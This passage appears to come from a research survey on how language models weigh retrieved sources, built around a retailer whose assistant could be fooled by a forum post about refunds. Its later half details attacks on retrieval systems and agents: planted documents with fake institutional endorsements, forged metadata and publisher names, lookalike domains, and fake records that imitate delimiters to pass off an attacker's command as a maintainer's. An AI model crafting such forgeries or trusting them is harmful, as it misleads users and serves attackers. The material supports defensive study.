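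The researchers asked about the observers in a separate conversation, though. This shows that the model could judge the sources when asked, but it may not have done so while choosing. Gemini's summary failed differently, because the model raised the problem and then failed to account for it. Reminding the model about the source when it chooses should help in the first case, but the second may need a check on the finished answer.

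Zhang and colleagues' reminders and rule for weighing evidence made two Qwen models rely more on track records. The researchers also added them in stages, which shows how much each one contributed. The figures are the effect of swapping the observers' records, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts about each observer restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
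| The same facts arranged by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Arranged facts plus a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, but arranging them neatly added little or nothing. The largest gain came from the rule, which contained no new information about the observers, so the models apparently needed to be told how to use a track record. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to any version of the prompt, yet it still identified the better observer 87% of the time.

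A rule for choosing between two sources may also not help when there is only one. Some models followed the rule in Ahdritz and Kleiman's prompt fairly well when Britannica disagreed with the weak source, but they almost completely ignored it when the weak source was alone. For the question about gifts, Larkfield would probably need to specify what to do when no official page covers the topic, for instance "If only forum posts answer the question, say that Larkfield has no published rule." None of these experiments tested an instruction like that.

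Newer benchmarks try to separate the possible failures. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguishes models that misjudge a source's reliability from those that judge it correctly but give that judgement too little weight. Rating whole sources has limits, because a forum can be an excellent source on whether headphones pinch and a poor one on refund rules. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) plants wrong values in search results and grades whether the model adopts the wrong value, blends it with the right one or abstains. The graders also record whether the model tells the user that something is wrong with the results, and attributing the answer to the results doesn't count. Grading the assistant's answer about gifts this way would be fairer than requiring a bare number.

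Models are much more reliable when a better answer is available. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the disagreement, 11 of their 13 models were right at least 96% of the time, including the Qwen models that had ignored track records. Claude also made no mistakes once it could check the planted codes. Adding a sentence about gifts to Larkfield's refund policy would probably work better than rewriting its prompt or labeling the forum post more clearly.

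## What models judge by when labels are missing or ignored

A chunk without a source label still contains clues about its quality. It may answer the customer's question directly or only touch on it, explain where a figure came from, mention a date, or sound like an official notice. Models respond to these features whether or not there is a label, and sometimes more than to the label itself. Some of the features are reasonable evidence, but the writer, who may be an attacker, controls nearly all of them.

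### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested models on text without source labels. They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the 512 tokens that best matched the question and left out the address, date and headings. The model saw one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and had to answer using only those two.

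Each paragraph's score was its win rate, which is how often the model gave that paragraph's answer when it appeared with an opposing one. Suppose a paragraph linking aspartame to cancer is paired with each of eight opposing paragraphs twice, once in each order. If the model gives the paragraph's answer, "yes", in 12 of the 16 prompts, the win rate is 75%.

For every model except GPT-4, five models in all, the best predictor of a high win rate was how closely the paragraph's embedding matched the question's. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, more information or a neutral tone had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially,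 although that line contains no evidence.

Retrieval selects chunks for relevance, so a chunk that closely matches the question is easier to find, and for these models it is also more convincing once found. For example, a forum thread titled "How long do I have to return headphones for a refund?" might repeat the customer's question word for word, while Larkfield's policy page talks about "eligible goods". The thread would then have both advantages over the policy page.

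Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. But their evidence about people comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites, and they didn't ask people to judge the paragraphs the models read. They also tested models from 2023, including LLaMA-2 and the first Claude Instant, and allowed only yes-or-no answers.

Schuster and colleagues, among others, later put source names into the prompt and found that models use them, so the 2024 result describes what happens when names are absent. Later work also found that newer models are strongly influenced by one feature of style, namely whether a text describes how its author worked out a number.

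### Position and dates

A report's position in the prompt can also affect a model's choice, though it is poor evidence. In the fictional cases where two observers disagree, Zhang and colleagues varied the time of an event independently of its report's position in the prompt. A sensible reader would consider the time and ignore the position. GPT-6 Sol did so, with an effect of 99.8 percentage points for event time and 0.2 for position. Qwen3.5-27B also used event time (52 points), but position changed its choices by 44 points. Position changed InternVL3.5-14B's choices by 39 points in the opposite direction, so no single ordering of chunks would suit every model.

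These position effects are easily weakened. When the researchers added irrelevant text about as long as their other additions, the effect in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 42 points to 16. Restating the relevant facts cut it to 7. An effect that large in a test with only two passages might therefore shrink or take another form in a longer prompt.

The quality of the evidence had surprisingly little effect on the models' choices. Some evidence, such as a photograph or log, showed the full identifier of the object in dispute, and some showed only part of it. This difference shifted choices by about 15 points at most, and by 5 points in GPT-6 Sol.

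### Statistics that can't be right

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) examined how a source's account of its own methods affects six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each model read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution such as a bank, an in-house analyst and a third party gave different estimates of the same quantity. The model then had to give its own.

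In one scenario, the quantity is the share of customers a company keeps. The analyst might simply report 75%, or add that the figure comes from 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts. A longer version also gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, which is plausible. Another gives an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossible for a sample of that size. The usual formula for the interval is:

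p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the interval is roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst would need about 8 million accounts to get the narrower interval. In two further versions, the analyst describes a method in technical terms that don't fit the task, with or without statistics.

To measure how far the model follows the analyst, the researchers used the Source Preference Index. (It is unrelated to Schuster and colleagues' SP, which measures a change in probability.)

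SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. If the analyst reports 75% and the others report 45%, 48% and 45%, then c is 46%. A model that answers 65% has an SPI of (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or 0.66. A score of 0 means the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's estimate.

When the analyst was the only one who disagreed, an estimate by itself had little influence. Adding the description of the method and valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average, and by 0.24 to 0.67 in individual models. The ill-fitting jargon had almost no effect, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that technical language alone doesn't help. The effect apparently depended on whether the method sounded suitable.

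Much of this is reasonable, since an analyst who explains a method deserves more weight than one who doesn't. But adding impossible statistics to the explanation of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Impossible statistics should not have increased it at all, and arguably should have reduced it.

### Catching the flaw and still using the number

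The models could often find these errors. When the researchers showed them only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In a public health scenario, the flaw was a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater samples and clinical cases, which is too high for such noisy measurements. Five models identified it at least 75% of the time, and GPT-5.4 identified it 20% of the time. In a marketing scenario, the analyst gave a p-value smaller than the experiment's design could produce, and no model caught this more than 23% of the time.

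So the marketing results mostly show that models lacked the knowledge, not that they failed to use it. The 74% combines all three scenarios, so it doesn't show the large difference between the other two. The table below shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which is another of the researchers' measures. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

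| Model | Retention: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Public health: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
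| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval about as much weight as no interval. This is quite close to good judgement, and it doesn't fit the researchers' broader claim that models can detect fabricated statistics but fail to use that ability. When asked to name the most credible source in this scenario, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time with the method alone, 98% with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones.

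The public health results support the claim much better. All six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one, although most could spot the problem when reviewing the message alone. The two messages differed only in the correlation, which was 0.71 in the valid version and 0.97 in the impossible one. A higher correlation normally means a better model, so perhaps the language models treated 0.97 as a sign of quality and didn't check whether it was possible.

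The review and the chat differed in task as well as in number of sources. In the review, the researchers told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for issues, and every model criticized every valid claim too. Nobody in the chat asked for a review, so the difference in task may explain part of the gap.

The flaw sometimes came up in the models' reasoning. Opus's reasoning questioned the retention interval in 15% of traces but still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those. One trace called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the same analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and answered 75%. Turning reasoning off in four of the models left the overall pattern the same.

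Cues in the chats that resemble source labels had very little effect. Hints of a conflict of interest moved the SPI by 0.018, and signs of the senior colleague's rank moved it by 0.000. However, the cues were indirect. One hint was the analyst's remark that it was the "same model I built when I sourced them", which implies that the analyst had a stake in the company but doesn't state it. The signs of rank were mentions of meetings with other partners. A plain label such as "this source profits from a high estimate" might have had more effect.

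### Asking models to check

Pradhan and Goley added three instructions to the prompt in turn. The first was to think critically about all the sources, and it had almost no effect. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist, under which the model had to compare the precision of each result with the sample size, check correlations against known limits, judge whether the method suited the study, and give less weight to any source that failed. The researchers treat the checklist as a best case because an operator could hardly write it without knowing the errors in advance.

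These are the SPI values without and with the checklist when the analyst was alone in disagreeing:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap without checklist | Gap with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
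| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The researchers describe the result as blanket skepticism, because every model that clearly lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost some trust in the valid ones. Opus, for instance, gave the valid statistics about a quarter less weight. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, so the checklist helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. The description also doesn't fit OLMo and Qwen, because the checklist increased their trust in both kinds.

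The general loss of trust in the first three models has a few possible causes. These models find fault with any statistical claim they are asked to review, whether or not it is valid. The analyst was also the main source to give any statistics. A checklist like this mostly lowers trust in sources that give details of their analysis, because a source that gives only a bare number can't fail a check on its confidence interval.

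Another possible cause is that the models have no general internal signal for numbers that can't be right. The researchers looked for one with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. Probes trained to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to tell valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56.

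With the analyst's message alone, the probes for statistics did much better, at 0.87 and 0.88, which suggests that the signal exists but gets lost among several competing sources. But these two scores count a probe that is consistently wrong as a success, because the activations differed in opposite directions for different kinds of error. The model may detect different kinds of impossible statistics without a shared signal, since detecting an interval that is too narrow requires different knowledge from detecting a correlation that is too high.

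For Larkfield, the risk would be greatest for numerical questions, such as how long refunds take. A forum member might claim to have surveyed 2,400 customers and found an average of 21.00 days, with an impossibly narrow confidence interval, while Larkfield's page says only "within a week". The assistant could prefer the survey because it looks like research. Software could recalculate simple intervals from the stated sample size before the text reaches the model. This would be more reliable than asking the model to be careful.

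### Text that sounds like the user

Role tags should be harder to ignore than a line beginning "Source:", because developers train models to use them. The training aims to teach models an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which resembles the ranking of roles in OpenAI's Model Spec. When a model still obeys a command hidden in a web page, it may have recognized the page as tool output and disregarded the ranking, or it may have mistaken the command for something the user wrote.

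Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue for the second explanation. They built "role probes" to measure which party a model takes a piece of text to come from. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each of five role tags: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a linear probe to tell from a token's activations which tag surrounded it. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the activations. Its output for the user role is a score the researchers call Userness:

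Userness(t) = P(user | h)

Here h is the model's internal state at token t. A score of 90% means the state closely resembles that of text inside a user tag.

The researchers applied the probes to messages from 200 real conversations, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags. If models went by the tags, Userness should have dropped to about zero inside the tool tags. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In one model, the wrong tag lowered Userness only from 99.7% to 87.6%. The score for the tool role never went above 20%, even though every word was inside a tool tag.

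A probe trained only on tags therefore responds strongly to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as the user" and "sounds like the user" as the same thing, and that style outweighs the tag when they conflict. This may go slightly too far, because the probe measures activations only along the directions that separated the tags in plain web text. A model could record the true tag elsewhere in its activations, where this probe wouldn't detect it. The probe's score also predicts what models do, which is better evidence that the score matters.

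For that test, the researchers hid a command in web pages that an agent was summarizing. The command was to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the text around it, using 212 templates, and measured the Userness of the command itself. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The relationship also held among templates that claimed the same role, so the wording of the claim doesn't fully explain it. Some other feature of the templates could still affect both Userness and the agent's behavior.

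In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models and measured resemblance to system messages instead. Successful attacks again scored higher than failed ones, though a method based on the model's attention predicted success better than the probes did.

Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears in the prompt, the less it looks like a system message to the model, and that inserting system tags did not change this. They suggest this is why long system prompts lose some of their effect.

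### From role tags to source labels

This result might also apply to documents. If a command can pass for the user's by sounding like the user, a forum post might pass for Larkfield's policy by sounding like a policy, regardless of its source label. The refund example would be a hard case because both chunks are written in the same official style.

That is only a hypothesis, because role tags and source labels differ. Role tags come from a small set and mark whose instructions the model should follow, while source labels are ordinary text that can be worded in many ways and bear on which facts to believe. A model could confuse the roles and still read a publisher's name correctly.

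Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this more directly by giving eight models trivia questions with a short note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. In the five open models, cautious wording had the smallest effect and "verified" the largest, so these models were reacting to the claimed authority and not just to the presence of a note. In most of the eight models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports the same difference between outside sources and users.

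In three of the open models, the researchers also compared the average activations with and without the note to find a "source direction", and found a "user direction" in the same way for claims by the user. Removing the source direction from the activations reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11 points. So the models' activations represent who a claim is attributed to, at least when the attribution is this blunt, and this affects their answers.

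Most of these prompts were bare questions with a note attached. When the researchers moved the note to a system message or a block marked as a retrieved document, removing the source direction reduced agreement by only 20 to 31 points. They inserted the text by hand instead of retrieving it with a search. The note also named no actual source and had no competing document, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a label and a style of writing conflict.

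Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared the influence of a source's name with that of an article's content, using models that read images. They showed the models screenshots of news articles and changed the outlet's name at the top. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they measured the log-odds of answering "yes" when asked whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source. The same articles averaged +6.3 under The New York Times and −4.6 under the National Enquirer. A respected outlet's name outweighed warning signs in the article, such as a lack of named sources, but a named author or an authority mentioned in the text did not.

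The researchers traced the effect to a few layers about two-thirds of the way through the model by copying activations between runs. However, their question was about the news source, so it was reasonable to rely on the name. Asking whether a particular claim was true would have been a fairer way to compare the influence of name and content.

These results suggest that a source label can have a strong effect of its own, as do the earlier experiments in which Dai and colleagues swapped outlet names and Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped "human" and "AI" labels. But those earlier experiments used well-known names or simple categories. Khan and colleagues found that labels the model doesn't recognize lose nearly all their effect, so style may matter more in those cases. "HeadphoneTalk" is probably closer to an unrecognized label than The New York Times is.

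Researchers could test the hypothesis directly with the method Ye and colleagues used, though none of these studies did. They would train probes on identical passages under different source labels, such as a company's policy page and a public forum, and apply the probes to forum posts written like official policy. If the probes classified the posts as policy pages despite their labels, and the model also repeated the posts' claims more often, the result for roles would also hold for sources.

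## How source labels are forged

A forged label is an attacker-controlled source label, or text that a model reads as one, that misstates where a chunk came from. Song and colleagues moved shops' addresses between products, and Dai and colleagues moved outlets' names between articles. In both studies, the false labels changed what models chose. Those researchers could edit the prompt directly, but an attacker usually can't and has to get the false label in through material that the system collects.

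Suppose a member of the HeadphoneTalk forum wants Larkfield's assistant to tell customers that they have 60 days. The false label can enter in four places:

| Where it enters | What the attacker must control | What the model reads | Most exposed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chunk's own text | The wording of one post | A passage that claims official backing | One with no source labels |
| A metadata field | A field that the augmenter copies, such as a thread title or display name | A false label in the proper place | One that builds labels from text on the page |
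| A lookalike name or domain | An account or web address that resembles Larkfield's | A label that is accurate but easy to misread | One that prints names or addresses |
| Imitated delimiters | The wording of one post, and some knowledge of the format | One chunk that looks like several, or seems to come from elsewhere | One that marks chunks with ordinary text |

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw a related distinction between prompt injections that claim authority in prose, which they class as social engineering, and those that make the same claim through tags or a fake tool result, which they class as structural spoofing. Attackers often combine techniques, and the typical attack template in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled used two of their six classes. Their scheme covers injected instructions, though, and the forum post needs to contain only a false number,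 not an instruction.

### A claim of official backing

In the simplest forgery, the post itself says that Larkfield has confirmed the 60 days. The attacker doesn't need to touch any label.

Early attacks on RAG used other methods. PoisonedRAG, from 2024, puts the target question at the start of the planted text so that the search will find it, then adds a passage supporting the wrong answer. It can plant several documents for one question, which helps it succeed. CorruptRAG plants a single document that describes the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information.

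AuthChain, the attack described in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), also needs only one document, and it adds an endorsement from an institution. GPT-4 writes the document in stages:

1. It works out what the question is asking for and which people, places or things the question connects.
2. It writes a passage that gives the wrong answer, and revises the passage until it covers all those connections. The researchers call this a chain of evidence.
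3. It writes an authority passage, in which a suitable institution endorses the wrong answer and a recent date makes the endorsement look current.
4. It merges the two passages.

The researchers planted one document for each of 300 questions from three standard datasets and tested six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3. The search passed five documents to the model. The attack success rate was the share of questions for which the model's answer contained the planted one. These are averages over the six models, in percent:

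| Planted document | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG (includes a command to give the wrong answer) | 56.0 | 36.0 | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one document | 59.5 | 44.8 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| Chain of evidence only | 72.5 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Authority passage only | 77.3 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| AuthChain (both) | 87.0 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 82.1 |

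The researchers report that authority content improved attack success by 10.0 to 18.6 points, based on comparing a document containing only the authority passage with the two older attacks. (The larger gap is 18.3 using the averages above.) The difference between the last row and the chain of evidence alone, 18.4 points, is a better estimate of what authority adds to a finished document.

Even that result reflects more than authority. The authority passage supports the wrong answer a second time, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can be very persuasive. The passage also adds a recent date, which would matter if the model treated the other documents as outdated.

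Retrieval also affects the comparison. The search found the authority passage for 99% of the HotpotQA questions, but only 65% of the Natural Questions and 68% of the MS-MARCO questions. Dividing each success rate by the retrieval rate gives about 85% for the authority passage on the last two datasets, and about 65% for the chain of evidence. So the authority passage seems harder to find but more convincing once found. This calculation is rough because the questions for which the search found the passage may also have been easier to attack.

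A second experiment better isolates the effect of the authority text. For each of 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, the researchers changed the answer in a genuine document to a wrong one, then made another version with authority text added. They gave the model altered documents mixed with correct ones in different proportions. The table gives the average attack success rate for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

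| Share of documents that were correct | Altered document | Altered document with authority text |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| Two-thirds | 12.8% | 45.3% |
| Three-quarters | 9.0% | 45.3% |

A majority of correct documents protected the models fairly well until the authority text was added. The models then gave the wrong answer almost half the time, even when three-quarters of the documents contradicted it. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers rose the most, from 2.5% to 46.1%. Larkfield therefore couldn't rely on extra copies of its policy page to outweigh one post that claims official backing, at least with models of that generation.

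AuthChain was less effective against systems that examined the evidence more carefully. Its average success rate fell from 82% to 42% under InstructRAG, which selects answers using explanations of how the documents support them. It fell to 33% under AstuteRAG, which checks the documents against the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG would be of little use for Larkfield's refund period, because the model probably never learned it.

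### A story about why the answer changed

ToxicRAG goes further than CorruptRAG by inventing a reason for the change. The planted document presents the right answer as what people used to believe, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists institutions that now agree on the wrong answer. In Larkfield's case, a post could say that the limit was 30 days until the rules changed. The genuine policy chunk would then seem to confirm the first half of the story. A date on the policy page could show that the story is false, but a template without labels would have dropped the date.

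Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, compared this attack with the older ones, allowing each a single document per question. They used four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 36% | 31% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 54% | 43% | 37% |
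| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 76% | 59% | 60% |
| AuthChain | 81% | 68% | 56% |
| ToxicRAG | 88% | 78% | 62% |

PoisonedRAG's documents usually ranked higher in the search results than ToxicRAG's, so a failure to reach the model doesn't explain PoisonedRAG's poor results. Rewording CorruptRAG's fixed text made a large difference on all three datasets. A claim that sounds natural seems to work better than a blunt announcement that everything else is outdated.

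The collections were unrealistically small. For Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents shared an index with only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half of what the search could find was false. False documents made up about a third of the HotpotQA collection and 1% of the MS-MARCO collection, where ToxicRAG did worst. Each figure comes from one run, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions.

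Asking for 5, 10 or 25 institutions made little difference to ToxicRAG's success, but Lu and colleagues didn't test the story with none, so the comparison can't show how much the institutions contribute. The victim model received the retrieved text without source labels, the question, and an instruction to answer from that text. The results therefore show how well claims of authority can work when no source label contradicts them.

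Agents that search the web also respond to this kind of claim. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), attacks that used signs of trustworthiness worked much better than those aimed at page code or search snippets. Most models seemed to need both an authority and apparent agreement between sources before they would endorse something unfamiliar. Counting only endorsements missed some of the damage, since under one of the strongest attacks, the answer still shifted substantially in 15% of the cases scored as failures.

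### False metadata copied faithfully

If Larkfield's template fills its "Source:" line with a thread title or display name, the label is text that a forum member wrote. Checking the augmenter's code for bugs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code is working as intended.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested false publisher names on systems that forecast events from the news. They searched a collection of 17.4 million articles and planted fabricated ones about each of 500 questions, such as whether a cryptocurrency company would become insolvent. With one small model, five planted articles raised the forecast probability of the outcome the attacker wanted by 0.215 on average, compared with 0.036 for five balanced articles on the same topics.

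The publisher's name made almost no difference. The shift was 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the outlets most common in the collection. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster does not use the source of the news. But the system turns the articles into bullet points before it makes a forecast, and that step may have removed the publisher's name, which could also explain the result.

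The false names did, however, get planted articles past a filter. When the system kept only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers, it blocked all planted articles from obscure sites. Relabelling the same articles with permitted names restored the full effect, a shift of 0.213. A false label can therefore change the model's answer even if the model never reads the label. The researchers set the publisher field themselves, so this result applies to systems that accept whatever name a page supplies.

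Rankings based on reputation have the same weakness. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a method that ranks less credible sources lower, but only where the metadata correctly identifies them. An attacker who can change the source type could use the method to their advantage.

Changing a field can also backfire. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes adding irrelevant or harmful information to a search result's title. The AI overview left the result out, even though the researchers had optimized its extract to be cited. A false publisher name would presumably look less out of place, but the experiment didn't test one.

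### When "metadata" means captions

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, studied an attack on systems that retrieve images together with text. They use "metadata" to mean captions, tags and alternative text, not the name of a source. Their attack is still relevant to source labels because people who can't change an image can often edit its metadata.

The systems score each image and its caption against the question with a weighted sum:

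score = α × (match between question and image) + (1 − α) × (match between question and caption)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. An attacker who doesn't change the image can raise only the second part. A language model writes several captions that contain the false answer, and the attacker discards any that fit the image too poorly, since a consistency check might catch them. The attacker then picks the remaining caption that best matches the question.

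Edemacu and Shokri added one false caption per question and tested four retrieval models with two answering models. The attack succeeded up to 91% of the time on one set of questions and 66% on another. On the first set, the system retrieved only one image with its caption, so when it retrieved the false caption, the model had no genuine caption to compare it with. The researchers counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared word for word in the false caption, so a short answer could occasionally match by accident.

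These captions contain the false answer itself. The experiment shows that a system can treat an editable description as evidence, but it doesn't show what happens when only the named publisher is false. For Larkfield, the closest equivalent would be a product photo captioned with a 60-day return period.

### Lookalike names and addresses

An attacker who can't change a field may be able to register a name that resembles a trusted source's. An address can begin with Larkfield's domain and still belong to somebody else, because the last part of the domain, just before the first slash, determines who owns it. If the template prints that address, the label is accurate, but a model that notices only the familiar words at the start would think the text came from Larkfield.

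*MalURLBench* (2026) compares two ways of disguising a malicious address. Addresses that placed a well-known domain inside a longer one averaged 60.89% on the benchmark's measure of vulnerability, while addresses containing a persuasive phrase averaged 71.5%. The researchers suggest that models have learned what the real domains look like and sometimes detect the odd structure. This would also explain why the persuasive phrases worked better, since they don't imitate a real domain that the model could compare them with.

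The benchmark tests whether agents accept malicious addresses, not whether they believe a claim on the page. Lookalike names, like the genuine names in Khan and colleagues' tests, also depend on the model recognizing them, so a forger does best with a form of the name that the model already knows. Larkfield is too small for its name to mean much to a model in general, but if a customer asked about Larkfield, any label containing that name would seem relevant.

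### Text that imitates delimiters

The remaining route uses only the post's own text, like a claim of official backing, but that text copies the layout of the prompt. The post could appear to end partway through, with a new source line and a second passage after it. The model might then read a forum member's words as a separate chunk from Larkfield's policy page. An attacker can learn the layout of a default template by reading the framework's public source code. (Text that imitates the special tokens of role tags is a related attack, which the application has to block before the text reaches the model.)

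Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, provide the most direct test of this route. They worked with the results of agents' tools, such as emails, calendar entries and comments on software projects. In these, the service supplies the sender or author and an outsider writes the body. The researchers put a fake record inside the body and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. In JSON, a common format for structured data, these were the shares of attacks in which the model returned the attacker's data:

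| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% |

Ordinary software puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a text field to mark it as content, so a parser keeps the whole body together. The models often treated these marks as the edge of a field despite the backslashes. The attack worked on GPT-5.2 about as often when the fake record used curly quotes or dollar signs, which aren't valid delimiters. A complete fake record worked much better than stray fields (31% to 43%, against 12% to 20%), so the overall shape apparently matters more than the exact characters.

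Choi and colleagues also attacked real coding agents. A developer asks the agent to apply a fix from a project's discussion page, but only one recommended by a maintainer. The attacker posts a comment containing what looks like a second comment, by a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as the maintainer's and tried to run the attacker's command. They asked for the user's approval first, but justified the command by saying it came from a maintainer.

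The developer's instruction to check authors was sensible, but it also gave someone a reason to invent a false one. Larkfield would face the same problem if it told its assistant to rely only on the company's own pages.

Detectors built to find hidden commands are a poor defense against fake records, which contain no command to the model. One detector flagged 326 of 935 ordinary prompt injections but none of the 108 attacks with false data. Adding an unpredictable string to each field name worked far better, cutting the attacks' success rate to 3% or less in the tests on JSON.

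### Forged status lines in retrieved documents

Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, tested a similar forgery in RAG itself. The attacker's document contains lines that look like the system's own notes, for instance a statement that the source is verified. Zhu placed a fake password or key in the document, told the model not to reveal such values, and measured how often it did. In one test, the same claim of authority appeared in different parts of the prompt:

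| Where the claim appeared | DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the value | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| System text | 15.0% | 87.0% |
| Document, written as metadata | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Document, written as a quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini relied heavily on the claim when it came from the system and ignored it when it came from the document, which is how a model should treat a label. DeepSeek followed the document's claim at least as readily as the system's. In a test that retrieved documents with LangChain-style code, an "official" line in the document had no effect on Gemini, but in a rerun Gemini revealed the value 29% of the time.

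The meaning of the forged line mattered as well as its format. With a third model, Qwen3.5-397B, the rate was 68.0% without a forged line, 69.0% with a nonsense label, and 83.5% with a line calling the document a trusted reference.

Chunking can break a forged label just as it can a genuine one. With DeepSeek, the forged lines raised the rate from zero to as much as 47% when the search combined embeddings with other scores. The rate reached only 3% when BM25 searched single paragraphs, probably because the forged line and the value often ended up in different chunks. An attacker could get around this by putting both in one sentence.

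Revealing a secret is a different failure from believing a false fact. A model could refuse to reveal a password whatever label a document contained, and still repeat the 60-day figure from a post with "verified" written in its text.

### What labels give the defender and the forger

Direct tests of forged source labels are scarce. Choi and colleagues forged authors in tool results, Zhu measured leaks, and Lu and Zhang's false publisher names may not have reached the final prompt. None of them put a forged publisher label beside a genuine one in a RAG prompt and measured which factual claim the model repeated. The effect of labels on an attack therefore has to be inferred from separate findings.

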